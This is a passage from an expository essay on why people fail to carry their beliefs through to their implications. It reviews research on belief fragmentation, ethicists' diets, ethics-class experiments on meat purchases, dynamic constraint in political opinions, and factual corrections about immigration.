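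People do miss implications, and *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* recounts the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's argument that one reason is fragmentation. Suppose the driver has two maps. One rules out the possibilities in which climate change isn't serious. The other rules out those in which it is serious and we shouldn't tax fuel. Each map still leaves open some possibilities in which we shouldn't tax fuel, so the driver can believe the premise and the conditional without believing the conclusion.

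In *Fragmentation and information access*, Elga and Rayo (2019) compare a compartmentalized mind to a phone book. An ordinary phone book and a reverse one, sorted by number, contain the same listings, but only with the reverse book can you quickly find whose number you have. People can often recall information in only one direction too. Elga and Rayo's character Jack can say at once that Beatrice Ogden lives in apartment 23-H, but he can't answer when asked who lives there. Elga and Rayo also ask whether any English word ends in "mt". Most people who struggle with this question already know the word "dreamt" and how to spell it. They can use that knowledge to write the word but not, at first, to answer the question.

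Elga and Rayo propose describing a person by an *access table*, which lists situations and the information available to the person in each. The driver's table might list "climate change is serious" as available when a pollster asks about the environment but not when the driver is looking at a ballot paper. The table predicts what the driver will do without explaining why. Elga and Rayo deliberately leave the mechanism open, and they warn that a table with too many finely drawn situations would merely list the person's habits.

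Bendaña and Mandelbaum (2021), in *The Fragmentation of Belief*, go further and say that fragmentation is how the mind actually stores information. On their account:

- People store information in separate fragments and can open one without opening the others.
- They automatically detect a conflict within a fragment, but not necessarily a conflict between fragments.
- They normally update one fragment at a time.
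- They may have copies of the same belief in several fragments, and the beliefs with the most copies are the hardest to change.

They think the most heavily copied beliefs are flattering ones about oneself, such as "I am a good person". If so, a campaigner who implies that the driver is a bad person is attacking the belief the driver is least likely to give up.

Their best evidence comes from people who keep using information they know was withdrawn. In a 1994 experiment by Johnson and Seifert, people read thirteen messages about a warehouse fire. The fifth placed cans of oil paint and gas cylinders in the room where the fire started, and the next message retracted this for one group. Ten minutes after the last message, 90 percent of those who had seen the correction still mentioned the paint or gas when answering questions about the fire. One explained that oil fires are hard to put out.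 Yet over 90 percent of them remembered the correction when the researchers asked about it.

Bendaña and Mandelbaum conclude that people believed both the false report and its correction, and used whichever one the question brought to mind. That is possible, but the questions prompted people to explain toxic fumes and an intense fire, and the messages had given them only one good explanation. Some may have repeated it without believing it. Bendaña and Mandelbaum assume that anyone who uses a claim to draw a conclusion believes it, and the experiment is much weaker evidence for anyone who doubts this.

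They also cite a finding by Vul and Pashler. When people guess a figure twice, such as the percentage of the world's airports that are in the United States, the average of their two guesses tends to be more accurate than either one, especially if the guesses are three weeks apart. Bendaña and Mandelbaum take this to mean that people consult different fragments each time. But averaging would also help if people consulted a single store of information and made a new random error with each guess, so the finding is only weak evidence for fragments.

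### Too many beliefs to check

The 2023 proposal behind the whale experiment, by Sommer, Musolino and Hemmer, explains inconsistency by the amount of work that checking beliefs takes, without appealing to fragments. Counting trios of beliefs understates that work, since any number of beliefs can conflict. The surest general method is to go through every combination of true and false for the claims involved and look for one that makes all the beliefs true. Each extra claim doubles the number of combinations. Ten claims give 1,024, and 300 give about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Logicians know many shortcuts, but people don't routinely apply them to everything they believe.

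On this view, it is surprising that people are as consistent as they are. Sommer and Lombrozo attribute some of this consistency to memory, which can bring related beliefs to mind together. Lewis may never have thought about the street, the railway and the angle between them at the same moment, and that could happen without a mind divided into compartments.

The two accounts can be combined. Elga and Rayo mention an earlier suggestion by Egan that we may need fragmented minds because our senses produce beliefs immediately and sometimes mislead us. If a mind kept all its beliefs in one store, a single false impression could spread to all of them. If checking beliefs is hard and mistakes spread easily, separate compartments might be a sensible design.

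Suppose the campaigner gets the driver to think about the climate and the tax together. Bendaña and Mandelbaum's account implies that the driver will automatically start revising if both beliefs are now in the same fragment. Sommer and colleagues also expect a revision, simply because the driver can now see the conflict. The whale experiment can't distinguish between the accounts, because both predict that people will fix clashes between answers placed side by side.

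The two accounts differ in what they predict after the driver repairs the old belief. If the driver has other copies of it, the repair may not last. Bendaña and Mandelbaum compare this to a well-known result in animal learning. A dog that learns in one room that a bell means food, and unlearns it in another, will salivate at the bell again back in the first room. Similarly, a driver who came round to the tax at the campaigner's stall might oppose it again at the pump. The account based on checking gives no particular reason to expect this. Bendaña and Mandelbaum point out that people's implicit biases can return soon after experimenters reduce them. This fits their account, though ordinary forgetting might produce the same pattern. A better test would get people to repair a belief in one setting and then question them in another.

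Bringing beliefs together may not be enough. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz gives the example of a bad chess player who knows the rules, looks carefully at the whole board and still chooses the worse of two moves. The player's information isn't in separate compartments, because the player used all of it but failed to work out what followed. In *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, Elga and Rayo partly allow for this by supposing that further "obvious" pieces of logic become available as a person's attention shifts. The campaigner's argument is harder than "whales are mammals" but easier than chess, so some drivers might need only a reminder while others need somebody to take them through it line by line.

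### Ethicists at dinner

Professional ethicists are a good test of weakness of will because ignorance and compartmentalization are poor explanations for any failure to act on their views. They know the arguments about eating meat, and many teach them.

Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014), in *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, surveyed 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other departments about eight moral issues. Sixty percent of the ethicists rated regularly eating the meat of mammals as morally bad, compared with 45 percent of the other philosophers and 19 percent of the other professors. But the three groups showed no statistically significant difference in whether they reported eating such meat at their previous evening meal. Overall, 39 percent said they had, according to Schwitzgebel's blog post *Meat Philosophy*.

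Moral opinion was related to diet. Among people who said they never ate mammal meat, 78 percent said eating it was bad, compared with 32 percent of those who sometimes ate it. Among the meat-eaters, though, those who disapproved seem to have eaten about as much as those who didn't. The survey can't show whether people stopped eating meat because they disapproved of it or came to disapprove after they had stopped.

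The meat-eaters who disapproved were probably not compartmentalizing, at least while they filled in the form, because it asked them about both the ethics of eating meat and what they had eaten for dinner. Some were presumably weak-willed. Others may have had a consistent position. The ethical question was about *regularly* eating meat, so a person could answer "bad" and still have eaten one steak that week. Plenty of people also think that something is slightly bad but not bad enough to give up, such as driving a little over the speed limit.

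Some philosophers would doubt that these professors meant what they said. In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates denied that anyone knowingly does the worse thing, and R. M. Hare argued in the 1950s that people who sincerely accept that they ought to do something will do it if they can. On Hare's view, an ethicist who condemns eating meat but eats it anyway either couldn't help it or didn't fully mean the condemnation. This view seems too simple, because people often break diets they sincerely believe in. They often regret it the next morning, which would be odd if they had never meant to keep the diet.

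Ethicists did no better on the other issues. Schwitzgebel and Rust find in their overview, *The Behavior of Ethicists*, that ethicists generally behave about as well as other professors, and are neither more nor less likely to act on their stated views. They report, however, that the link between stated view and behaviour was strongest among ethicists for voting and weakest among ethicists for giving to charity. Years of thinking about moral arguments apparently don't make people reliably better at acting on them.

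### Students at lunch

The professors had mostly settled their opinions long before the survey. To test whether an argument can change what people do, researchers have to give it to people who haven't already made up their minds. In UC Riverside's 2020 announcement of such an experiment, Schwitzgebel said factory-farmed meat was a good topic because the public is divided and open to persuasion, most philosophers agree that the average North American should eat less of it, and meat purchases are easy to count.

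In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes to study the ethics of either eating meat or charitable giving. Each student read an article, could watch a related video, and attended a 50-minute discussion group. Afterwards, 43 percent of the students who had studied eating meat agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29 percent of those who had studied charitable giving.

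The researchers then examined 13,642 campus restaurant receipts from 495 of the students. Among those who had studied the ethics of eating meat, the share of purchases of at least $4.99 that contained meat fell from 52 to 45 percent, while it stayed at 52 percent in the other group. Daily Nous' *Moral Philosophy Courses Can Change Students' Behavior*, an early report on the study, adds that the researchers saw no rebound during the two months of monitoring. The researchers also handed out food vouchers as a second measure, but too few students used them to show an effect.

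The receipts largely rule out insincere agreement, because students had little reason to skip a burger days later just to impress a teaching assistant. But the teaching combined a written argument, a video and an hour of talking with classmates, so the experiment can't show which of these caused the effect.

In *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2023) therefore ran a follow-up with 730 students in three more classes. All of them read and discussed an argument for vegetarianism by the philosopher James Rachels, and half also watched a video with footage from factory farms. Agreement that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37 percent to 54 percent, and watching the video made no difference.

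The students' purchases also changed again. Among the 113 whose receipts the researchers had, meat fell from 51 to 42 percent of larger purchases, and it may have fallen further among those who saw the video. Meat's share stayed constant among 226 students who hadn't taken the lesson. This comparison is weaker than the earlier study's because students weren't randomly assigned to the lesson, but Schwitzgebel and colleagues note that a separate 2020 experiment by Jalil and colleagues also found that teaching of this kind led students to buy less meat.

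These are real effects on behaviour from very little teaching, but they are far from full carry-through. The 2023 study asked students to pledge anonymously to avoid factory-farmed meat for 24 hours, and only 39 percent pledged. If the same students answered both questions, at least 15 percent called eating it unethical and then declined to give it up for a day. The researchers put the ethics question next to the pledge, so it's hard to blame compartmentalization. Those students may have been weak-willed, or they may have denied a linking premise by thinking that one person's lunch makes no difference.

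People who act on arguments for giving to charity have to make a similar sacrifice. Singer's most famous argument is that if you would ruin your clothes to save a child drowning in a shallow pond, you should also give up some money to save a child far away. In a preregistered experiment published in 2020, Matthew Lindauer, Singer and several colleagues found that reading a version of this argument increased people's donations about as much as an emotional appeal with a picture of a child in need. This is good evidence that a moral argument can lead people to give some money. But Singer concludes that people should keep giving, possibly for the rest of their lives, and a single donation in a study is a small part of that.

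### Should people follow arguments wherever they lead?

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander thinks that failing to act on an argument is often wise. His *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013) presented this idea as a new angle on compartmentalization, and a lightly edited version from 2019 describes how he came to it. As a young man he read Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around a series of cosmic disasters, and found him completely convincing. Then he found the rebuttals just as convincing, and so on through the replies to the rebuttals. He finally broke out of this by reading other cranks. Some argued nearly as well as Velikovsky, but their theories contradicted each other, so he must have been falling for false arguments.

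He decided that he couldn't judge arguments about ancient history and would accept what the professors said. If somebody now shows him a brilliant case for rewriting the Bronze Age, he will agree that it makes sense and refuse to change his mind. Alexander says this is the correct Bayesian response, and he is right if his description of himself is accurate. The odds that a claim is true, after you hear a convincing argument for it, are

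prior odds × P(the argument convinces you | the claim is true) / P(the argument convinces you | the claim is false).

Suppose a claim starts with a 5 percent chance of being true, and you then hear an argument for it that convinces you. If arguments for false claims convince you just as often as arguments for true ones, the chance stays at 5 percent. If arguments for true claims convince you four times as often, it rises to about 17 percent. For an expert whom they convince fifty times as often, it rises to about 72 percent. A novice should therefore hardly change their mind in response to an argument that should move an expert a lot.

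Alexander is aware of both the argument and its conclusion, so this isn't really compartmentalization as defined above. He rejects a linking premise, that an argument he finds convincing is probably sound. His position is therefore coherent, unlike that of Carroll's tortoise, which had no reason for holding out. Alexander thinks most people behave the same way without saying why. In his view, they refuse to be talked into beliefs that sound weird because otherwise any swindler or smooth-talking politician could convince them of anything.

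Phil Goetz made a related argument about whole cultures in *Reason as Memetic Immune Disorder* (2009). He observed that people who grow up in a religion learn which of its commandments they can quietly ignore, while adult converts sometimes try to obey all of them. Goetz compared these blind spots to antibodies because they let a community live with a dangerous idea by stopping people from acting on it. A clever person who reasons away the blind spot but keeps the idea may do something terrible.

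Goetz's evidence is mostly anecdote. One reader replied that converts are likely to be zealous anyway, since only a fairly zealous person changes religion in adulthood. Still, Goetz is right that if one of your beliefs is false, becoming more consistent can make you act worse. If you can't tell which belief is false, you have some reason to be cautious about unwelcome conclusions.

The strongest objection is that the same caution blocks good arguments, and Goetz gives the best example. Americans long professed that all people are equal, but their blind spots were so large that many of them kept slaves and denied women the vote. To accept the implication, they would have had to believe something that sounded weird and give up a great deal. Goetz suggests treating repulsion as a warning that reasoning has gone wrong, but many slaveholders would have felt repelled by abolition. Alexander concedes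 much of this. He says that people who never learn to distrust arguments are more likely to become terrorists or followers of Velikovsky, but that only such people can discover that something everyone takes for granted is wrong.

Alexander's defence also covers fewer cases than it seems to. He defers to archaeologists about the Bronze Age, rather than keeping whatever he already believed, because he thinks they can tell good arguments from bad ones in their field. A driver who distrusts clever arguments about climate policy can't use this defence to keep opposing the fuel tax by default. They would have to find out what most economists think of fuel taxes and give that more weight than the price of fuel.

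## Whether changing one belief changes connected beliefs

Suppose the driver looks up what economists think and decides that fuel taxes work after all. The driver probably has other opinions that seem related, such as views on congestion charges or on whether governments spend money sensibly, and these may or may not change too. In his 1964 essay *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*, the political scientist Philip Converse distinguished two ways opinions can be connected.

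*Static constraint* is how well one of a person's opinions predicts the others at a single moment. If you know that an American senator wants lower taxes, you can usually guess their view on gun control. *Dynamic constraint* exists when changing one opinion causes related opinions to change. Carry-through from a premise to its implication is one kind of dynamic constraint.

Converse argued that politicians and party activists have a lot of static constraint and that ordinary voters have little. He also doubted that voters have much dynamic constraint, because they mostly pick up new opinions from other people rather than working them out from opinions they already hold.

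Opinions can be correlated for reasons other than logic. *Can Large Language Models Predict Associations Among Human Attitudes?* (2025) includes ideology and social influence among the reasons, along with logical implication and beliefs about cause and effect. One of its examples is that conservatives tend to be sceptical of modern art and to oppose legal abortion. There is little reason to expect a conservative who comes to like modern art to change their mind about abortion as a result.

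Opinions can also move together without being correlated. Suppose an article makes everyone one point more favourable to policy A and, because people connect the two policies, one point more favourable to policy B. The correlation between the two opinions stays the same. A single survey therefore can't measure dynamic constraint, however many questions it includes.

### Trains, taxes, veterans and bankers

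Coppock and Green (2022), in *Do Belief Systems Exhibit Dynamic Constraint?*, set out a test of whether changing one belief changes connected beliefs. Researchers randomly assign some people to receive information that bears on issue A but not directly on issue B, and then ask everyone about both. If opinions on A change and opinions on B don't, the two aren't dynamically connected, at least for these people and this information. The test only works if the information changes opinions on A by a fair amount, since otherwise there is little change that could spread to B.

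Their main experiment used four real newspaper opinion pieces, each taking a libertarian position. One, written after an Amtrak train crash, argued that user fees should pay for transport. In another, Senator Rand Paul argued for a flat tax of 14.5 percent. A third proposed private insurance for military veterans, and the fourth defended Wall Street. People read one piece or none, and then answered four questions on each of the four issues.

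Coppock and Green ran the experiment on two samples of the public, recruited through the online platforms MTurk and Lucid, and on an "elite" sample of congressional staff, journalists, political professionals and people in finance. Of the elite sample, 71 percent had a graduate degree and 97 percent said they read the news at least daily.

| | MTurk | Elite | Lucid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,001 | 2,181 | 2,524 |
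| Average correlation between answers on the same issue | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.12 |
| Average correlation between answers on different issues | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| Effect of a piece on its own issue (standard deviations) | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.245 |
| Effect of a piece on the other issues (standard deviations) | 0.004 | 0.01 | −0.02 |

As Converse described, the correlations show more static constraint among the elite than among the public. But the opinion pieces changed opinions on their own subject and almost nothing else. In the three samples combined, the average effect on other issues was 1.4 percent of the direct effect, with a 95 percent confidence interval (roughly, the range of values compatible with the data) from −8 to 6 percent. Coppock and Green asked people again ten days and a month later, in case they needed time to think, and still found no spread to other issues.

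The estimate for the elite sample is less precise than the pooled estimate. Its interval runs from about −26 to 26 percent, so an opinion piece might have moved elites' other opinions by as much as a quarter of its direct effect. This uncertainty matters because Converse's account implies that elites should see how the issues fit together.

Coppock and Green also mention a possible flaw in any test of this kind. The people whose minds an article changes may be those whose opinions were loosely connected to begin with. Someone with closely connected beliefs might resist the article altogether, so the researchers wouldn't learn what happens when that person does change their mind.

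### Related issues and implied ones

The four pieces share an outlook, but accepting one does not require accepting another. The piece on veterans argued that Congress would be slower to start wars if it had to fund veterans' benefits in advance. The piece on Wall Street argued that banks get money to companies that make useful things, such as smartphones. A reader could find both convincing and still have no reason to change their mind about income tax.

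To get from one issue to another, a reader would need a linking premise such as "government usually makes things worse". A reader who took each argument on its own terms would not have acquired that premise. By the earlier benchmark, the gap between P(B|A) and P(B|not A) was probably close to zero for many readers. If so, consistency required their views on the other issues to stay the same. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people don't apply a lesson from one part of politics to another unprompted, but much weaker evidence about whether they accept what their beliefs imply.

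Coppock and Green tried to use more closely related issues. They asked people whether employers should have the right to refuse to hire gay men and lesbians, and for half of them the question specified employers with deep religious convictions. That wording raised agreement on a seven-point scale by 0.44 points among 1,087 people and by 0.41 points in a replication with 2,954. It did not make people more sympathetic to officials who object to issuing marriage licences to same-sex couples, or clearly change their views on same-sex marriage or prayer in schools.

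This experiment may not have changed anyone's opinion, which makes it weaker than it looks. The two groups answered different questions, and a person can consistently think that religious employers deserve an exemption and other employers don't. Everyone was also asked a question about officials that mentioned religious objections, so the comparison group got the same reminder.

A better case comes from an experiment on inequality by Kris-Stella Trump and Ariel White, which Coppock and Green reanalysed and repeated. Everyone saw a graph of the same figures for income inequality in the United States. For one group, the vertical axis ran from 0 to 100, which made the rise look trivial. For the other, it covered only the range of the data, which made the rise look steep. In the first group, 39 percent believed that inequality had risen, compared with 66 percent in the second. In the replication,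 the figures were 45 and 68 percent.

People then rated statements about whether the economic system is fair. Those who saw the steep graph defended the system slightly less, by 0.18 standard deviations in the original study and 0.07 in the replication, but neither difference was statistically significant. Coppock and Green interpret this as evidence of little or no dynamic constraint, even though inequality and fairness are closely linked in theory.

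The data also fit a modest amount of it. Averaging the two results, with more weight on the more precise one, gives a fall of about 0.10 standard deviations, and the confidence interval runs from a fall of 0.21 to almost exactly zero. Now suppose that believing inequality has risen makes a person 20 percentage points more likely to call the system unfair. The steep graph persuaded about 25 percent of people, so the share calling the system unfair should rise by

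0.25 × 0.20 = 0.05,

or 5 percentage points. On a yes-or-no question that splits people about evenly, that is an effect of 0.10 standard deviations. People who think rising inequality is a minor reason to call the system unfair would therefore produce about the result these researchers got. Someone who already thought the system unfair, or who thinks that large fortunes are fair if people earned them, would have no reason to move.

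### How elites come to agree with themselves

If changing one opinion doesn't change related ones, it's unclear why the elite's opinions are correlated. Coppock and Green suspect that pressure from other people keeps them consistent. For example, colleagues, interest groups and the press will criticise a member of Congress who campaigns for small government and then votes for a large new programme.

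The researchers tested a mild version of this. They asked people whether they preferred a smaller government with fewer services or a larger one with more, and then whether federal spending on education should go up or down. The two answers clashed for 30 percent of people in one sample and 24 percent in the other. The researchers politely pointed out the clash to half of these people and asked about education again. Then they asked everyone whose answers had clashed about five other areas of spending, including defence and foreign aid.

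The outcome was an average score from −1 (cut all five) to 1 (increase all five). Among people who had said they wanted smaller government, those who were not challenged scored 0.32 in one sample and 0.23 in the other. The challenge lowered these scores by 0.17 and 0.15, respectively. Too few people had preferred larger government for the researchers to say much about them.

This resembles the whale experiment, in which people were more consistent when the questions presented the relevant beliefs together. It is also the clearest sign in Coppock and Green's work that one premise can affect several conclusions, since a remark about education affected answers about pensions and defence. But even after the challenge, people who said they wanted smaller government still wanted more spending on balance. A few may have chosen "decrease" only to avoid being challenged again, and no one lost any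 services by choosing it.

### When nearby attitudes did move

Other researchers have found that a change in one opinion spreads to others. The best evidence is from Turner-Zwinkels and Brandt (2022). Their paper, *Belief system networks can be used to predict where to expect dynamic constraint*, treats a belief system as a network of attitudes, with lines joining those that go together. Two attitudes are close if a short or strong path connects them. If change spreads along the lines, then when one attitude changes, those close to it should change more than distant ones.

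The researchers ran two experiments with about 3,000 Americans in each. They first surveyed people's attitudes and used the answers to map the network of attitudes and preregister predictions of which would change and by how much. Later, they randomly assigned people to a control group or to a treatment aimed at one attitude. The target attitude concerned terrorism or banking in one experiment and crime or banking in the other. The treatments changed their target attitudes. Other attitudes also changed, and those closer to the target in the network typically changed more.

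This result is more encouraging for the campaigner than the op-ed study, and the predictions were recorded beforehand. But it doesn't show whether the change spread from one attitude to the next. Like the film about floods, a message about terrorism may alarm people and so affect several attitudes directly. Those direct effects would most likely be on the attitudes closest to terrorism, so both explanations predict the same pattern.

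This problem is hard to avoid. In their supplementary materials, Coppock and Green (2020) list every arrangement of causes that their assumptions allow, and both attitudes would change in 17 of them. The change passes through a belief system in only 8 of those. Turner-Zwinkels and Brandt did find that changes in the other attitudes were related to changes in the targeted one, but a message that affected both directly could also produce that relationship.

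Research on terrorism gives some support to each side. *An anger-based framework for understanding terrorism-driven shifts* (2025) reports three experiments with 2,395 people in which anger was the main reason terrorism changed people's attitudes. Anger could easily affect several opinions at once, but the shifts were fairly narrow, which counts against the idea that a frightening message changes all related opinions.

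The experiments also differ in what they count as another attitude. Turner-Zwinkels and Brandt found most movement in attitudes close to the target, which may be nearly the same opinion in different words. Coppock and Green asked about separate areas of policy. Both results could be right if change spreads only to closely related attitudes. There is at least one exception, which Coppock and Green cite. In a 2016 experiment by David Broockman and Joshua Kalla, doorstep conversations about transgender rights also changed people's opinions on gay rights.

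### What network models predict

Network models of belief systems are now popular. Brandt and Sleegers (2021), in *Evaluating Belief System Networks as a Theory of Political Belief System Dynamics*, argue that a good theory needs causal connections between the parts of a belief system as well as influences from outside it, and that a network can include both. In such a network, changing a well-connected attitude should shift many others, and simulations described in *An attitude network analysis of post-national citizenship identities* predict this for attitudes to citizenship. But simulations of this kind assume that a change in one attitude will spread to the attitudes connected to it, and Coppock and Green's experiments cast doubt on that assumption.

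Central attitudes don't seem to be harder to change than others, though we would expect them to be if other attitudes held them in place. Brandt and Vallabha (2023) tested this in *Inter-attitude centrality does not appear to reduce persuasion for political attitudes* by trying to persuade conservatives in one experiment and liberals in two more, nearly 3,500 people in all.

Attention plays a larger part in some newer models. *Networks of Beliefs* (Dalege, Galesic and Olsson, 2025) proposes that a person's beliefs can clash with each other or with what the person thinks other people believe, and that how much dissonance the person feels depends on what they are attending to. This would explain why somebody could read about Amtrak without reconsidering the flat tax.

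Predicting which belief people will give up is harder. *Using a cognitive network model of moral and social beliefs to explain belief change* tested a network model on beliefs about the safety of vaccines and genetically modified food. The model predicted how much people's beliefs would change but not whether people would become more or less accepting. A campaigner relying on dissonance theory would also be unable to predict the direction of change.

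### Telling people that two issues are linked

If people fail to connect issues because searching through all their beliefs takes too much work, as Sommer and colleagues proposed, then somebody else could do the searching for them. The sociologist Turgut Keskintürk turned this idea into a small model and an experiment. Keskintürk (2025), in *Dynamic Constraint and Other Beautiful Lies*, supposes that a person will bring two beliefs into line only if

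λ(a − b)² > ck.

Here a and b are the strengths of the two beliefs, from 0 to 1, λ is how much the person minds a mismatch, and k is the effort of searching. c is 1 if the person gets no help and smaller if a cue points out the connection. Suppose a is 0.9, b is 0.5, λ is 1 and k is 0.2. Without help, the penalty for the mismatch is 0.16, which is less than the effort of 0.2, so the person leaves it alone. If a cue halves the effort to 0.1, repairing the mismatch becomes worthwhile.

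Keskintürk randomly assigned 2,414 Americans to five groups. One group saw information about income inequality, using the same trick with the graph's axis. Another saw information about social mobility, meaning people's chances of moving up or down the economic ladder. Two more groups saw the same information, one topic each, and were then told, as a cue, that some experts think inequality and mobility may be linked. The fifth was a control group.

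The information clearly changed beliefs about its own subject. It had no detectable effect on beliefs about the other subject, with or without the cue. The estimates for the groups that saw a cue were in the predicted direction but too imprecise to distinguish from zero. If the groups were about equal in size (roughly 480 people each), the experiment had an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.18 standard deviations, so it could easily have missed a smaller one. Economic preferences did not change along with beliefs either. When Keskintürk showed people their own answers about inequality and mobility, most said the answers were consistent.

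They may well have been right. Keskintürk's model treats two beliefs as consistent when they are equally strong, but someone can be 90 percent sure that inequality has risen and only half sure that mobility is low. Incomes can grow further apart while people still move up and down the income ranking. The cue was also weak, since it was only a statement that some experts see a possible connection. Coppock and Green challenged people much more directly, by showing them two of their own answers and telling them that the two conflicted.

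Keskintürk also says that many researchers have apparently looked for dynamic constraint, found little and left the results unpublished. Keskintürk didn't try to publish this experiment in a journal either, and posted the data online instead. The published research on dissonance may be missing similar results.

For a change in one view to spread to a related one, people may need to think for longer rather than receive a hint. Bustos, Paredes and colleagues (2025), in *Extended Persuasion*, asked 213 students to list good or bad things about the Mediterranean diet, then asked for their opinion of the diet and, supposedly for another study, their opinion of overweight people. Students who liked the diet more thought less of overweight people, but only if they had listed many thoughts. The effect was small, and the instruction to list good or bad points had no significant effect of its own on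 attitudes to overweight people. In a second study, on coffee and chocolate, the researchers used a memory task to control how much people could think, and again found that attitudes spread more when people could think more.

These attitudes weren't connected by implication, since olive oil being good for you is no reason to think badly of anyone's weight. More thinking may help a change in one attitude spread to others, but the change can spread through prejudices as well as arguments.

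### Corrected facts and unchanged attitudes

The campaigner may prefer to correct a factual mistake, assuming that the driver's opinions rest on it. Immigration seems ideal for this approach. In a study that the political scientist John Sides recalled in Good Authority, Americans guessed that 28 percent of the population was born abroad, when the true figure was 12 percent. One might reasonably expect people who learn the true figure to worry less about immigration.

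In seven survey experiments over 11 years, Hopkins, Sides and Citrin tested whether correcting people's estimates of the immigrant population changes their views on immigration (*The Muted Consequences of Correct Information about Immigration*, 2019). In one experiment, estimates fell by 6 percentage points among people who saw the right figure and by 11 points among those whose own guess the researchers explicitly corrected (Sides, *Americans vastly overestimate the number of immigrants*, 2018). But the information did not consistently change people's views on how immigration affects the country or on whether there should be more or less of it.

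*Political and Nonpolitical Belief Change Elicits Behavioral Change* (Vlasceanu, McMahon and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2020 study by Brendan Nyhan and colleagues in which correcting Donald Trump's false statements made people's beliefs more accurate but did not change their opinion of him. In an earlier study by Briony Swire and colleagues, corrections also made beliefs more accurate but did not change people's intention to vote for Trump.

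Some of these people may have been inconsistent, but only if the fact was a reason for their attitude. A voter who supports Trump for cutting taxes can learn that a statement about crime was false and still support him without contradiction. Somebody who dislikes immigration because they want everyone around them to speak English probably never cared whether the figure was 12 percent or 28. The dislike may even have produced the guess, in which case correcting the guess would not reduce the dislike.

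### Finding the belief that matters

Whether changing a belief also changes a person's attitude depends a good deal on the belief's *relevance*, meaning how much the attitude depends on it. In the benchmark, relevance is the gap between P(B|A) and P(B|not A). Researchers usually decide which fact ought to be relevant and give everyone the same correction.

*When Information Affects Attitudes* (2025) describes two experiments in which a language model questioned each participant about an issue they felt strongly about and picked out the "focal" belief, which the person had described as central to their attitude. Participants were then randomly assigned to receive a message that argued against the focal belief with facts, a message that argued against another belief relevant to the attitude that they hadn't mentioned, or a placebo message.

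Both kinds of argument weakened the belief they targeted, and the beliefs were still weaker a week later. But arguing against the focal belief changed the attitude more, and for longer. This is some of the best evidence that whether a change in belief carries through depends on picking the right premise. It suggests that the campaigner should ask what the driver's main objection to the tax is before talking about glaciers.

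The design can't quite prove that the change in belief caused the change in attitude. An argument that addresses someone's main concern may also be more persuasive for other reasons, for instance because the person reads it more carefully. The same problem arises with the message about terrorism. This uncertainty hardly matters to the campaigner, because the practical advice would be the same either way.

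Studies of immigration partly support this. Kustov and Landgrave (2023) suspected that earlier corrections had failed because they weren't relevant enough. In *Informing Voters About Immigration Policy Fosters Pro-immigration Views*, they told people how difficult it is to enter the United States legally, and support for more open policies rose. That seems sensible, since "they should come here legally" is a common argument against immigrants and depends on legal entry being possible.

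However, a fact that seems relevant to a researcher may not be relevant to anyone else. Rovelo, Hyde and Landgrave (2026), in *Why Does Corrective Information Have a Muted Effect on Immigration Attitudes?*, addressed a frequent complaint by correcting beliefs about how much Mexican immigrants use welfare, and again found only a muted effect. In their subtitle, they attribute this to motivated reasoning and "shifting goalposts", which would mean that people find a new reason once they lose the old one. If so, a belief can be somebody's stated reason for an attitude even when the attitude doesn't depend on it.

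### From changed beliefs to donations

Vlasceanu and colleagues looked beyond attitudes reported on surveys and tested whether people whose beliefs change will also move money. In the first of two experiments, 183 people rated the accuracy of 16 statements about health, such as that a child's untreated wandering eye can lead to permanent loss of vision. They then divided $100 of the researchers' money among campaigns to raise awareness of each topic. After reading which statements the evidence supported, they rated the statements again and could change how they had divided the money.

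People tended to move money towards campaigns whose message they had come to believe and away from those they had come to doubt. This inference is very short and needs no linking premise about fairness or other countries. Once you learn that allergy shots don't help with food allergies, you can see that there is no point in a campaign telling people that they do.

Donating also cost participants nothing, since the money was somebody else's, and at the end they learned that the campaigns were imaginary. Vlasceanu and colleagues estimated that changes in belief accounted for only about a third of the evidence's effect on donations. The rest may have come from participants taking the evidence as a cue about what to do, though the researchers note that analyses of this kind are unreliable.

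In the second experiment, which was preregistered, 393 people each received $10 and could keep any part of it instead of donating it. The eight statements were political, and each party's supporters tended to believe half of them. One statement was that millions of American children had witnessed a shooting in the past year. Changes in belief again predicted changes in donations, even though people could keep the money. However, $10 that a researcher has just handed over is easier to give away than $10 from one's wages.

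When the researchers looked at the parties separately, the connection appeared only among Democrats, on topics that Democrats favour. This analysis was exploratory, and the sample had 256 Democrats but only 137 Republicans, so the researchers could easily have missed a weaker connection among Republicans. They also collected the data at an unusual time, days before a Democratic president took office in January 2021. The result suggests that a Democrat can accept a fact on a Republican topic, such as publicly funded abortions, and still not want to pay for a campaign about it. This isn't necessarily inconsistent, because believing that something happens doesn't commit anyone to publicising it.

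Research generally finds a weak connection between belief and behaviour. *Understanding Belief-Behavior Correspondence* (Granados Samayoa and Albarracín, 2025) cites a synthesis of many earlier meta-analyses that found an average correlation of 0.17, which means that differences in belief account for about 3 percent of the differences in behaviour. The correlations measure static constraint, or how closely beliefs and actions match, so the effect of changing a belief could be smaller or larger. The studies also tend to consider one belief at a time, while people usually act for several reasons and sometimes can't act at all, as when someone believes in a vaccine but has no clinic that offers it.

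Granados Samayoa and Albarracín propose that a belief affects behaviour only when the person draws an inference from one to the other. They expect people to do so more often when they are deciding what to do than when they are only gathering information, and more often when the inference is short. They also predict that distraction will disrupt long chains of inference more than short ones. The belief that climate change is real concerns only whether something exists, so getting from it to a vote takes more steps than getting there from the belief that a particular tax will cut emissions. The people in the donation experiments had one short step to take and were asked on a form where the money should go, whereas a driver who has just watched a documentary about melting ice has several steps to take and has not been asked to decide anything.

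## Motivated reasoning: rejecting or reinterpreting the premise

The more steps an argument takes to get from melting ice to a fuel tax, the more chances a driver has to stop accepting it. The reasons discussed so far have mostly been innocent, such as missing a connection or doubting that the tax would work. But petrol is expensive, so the driver would also prefer the campaigner's argument to fail.

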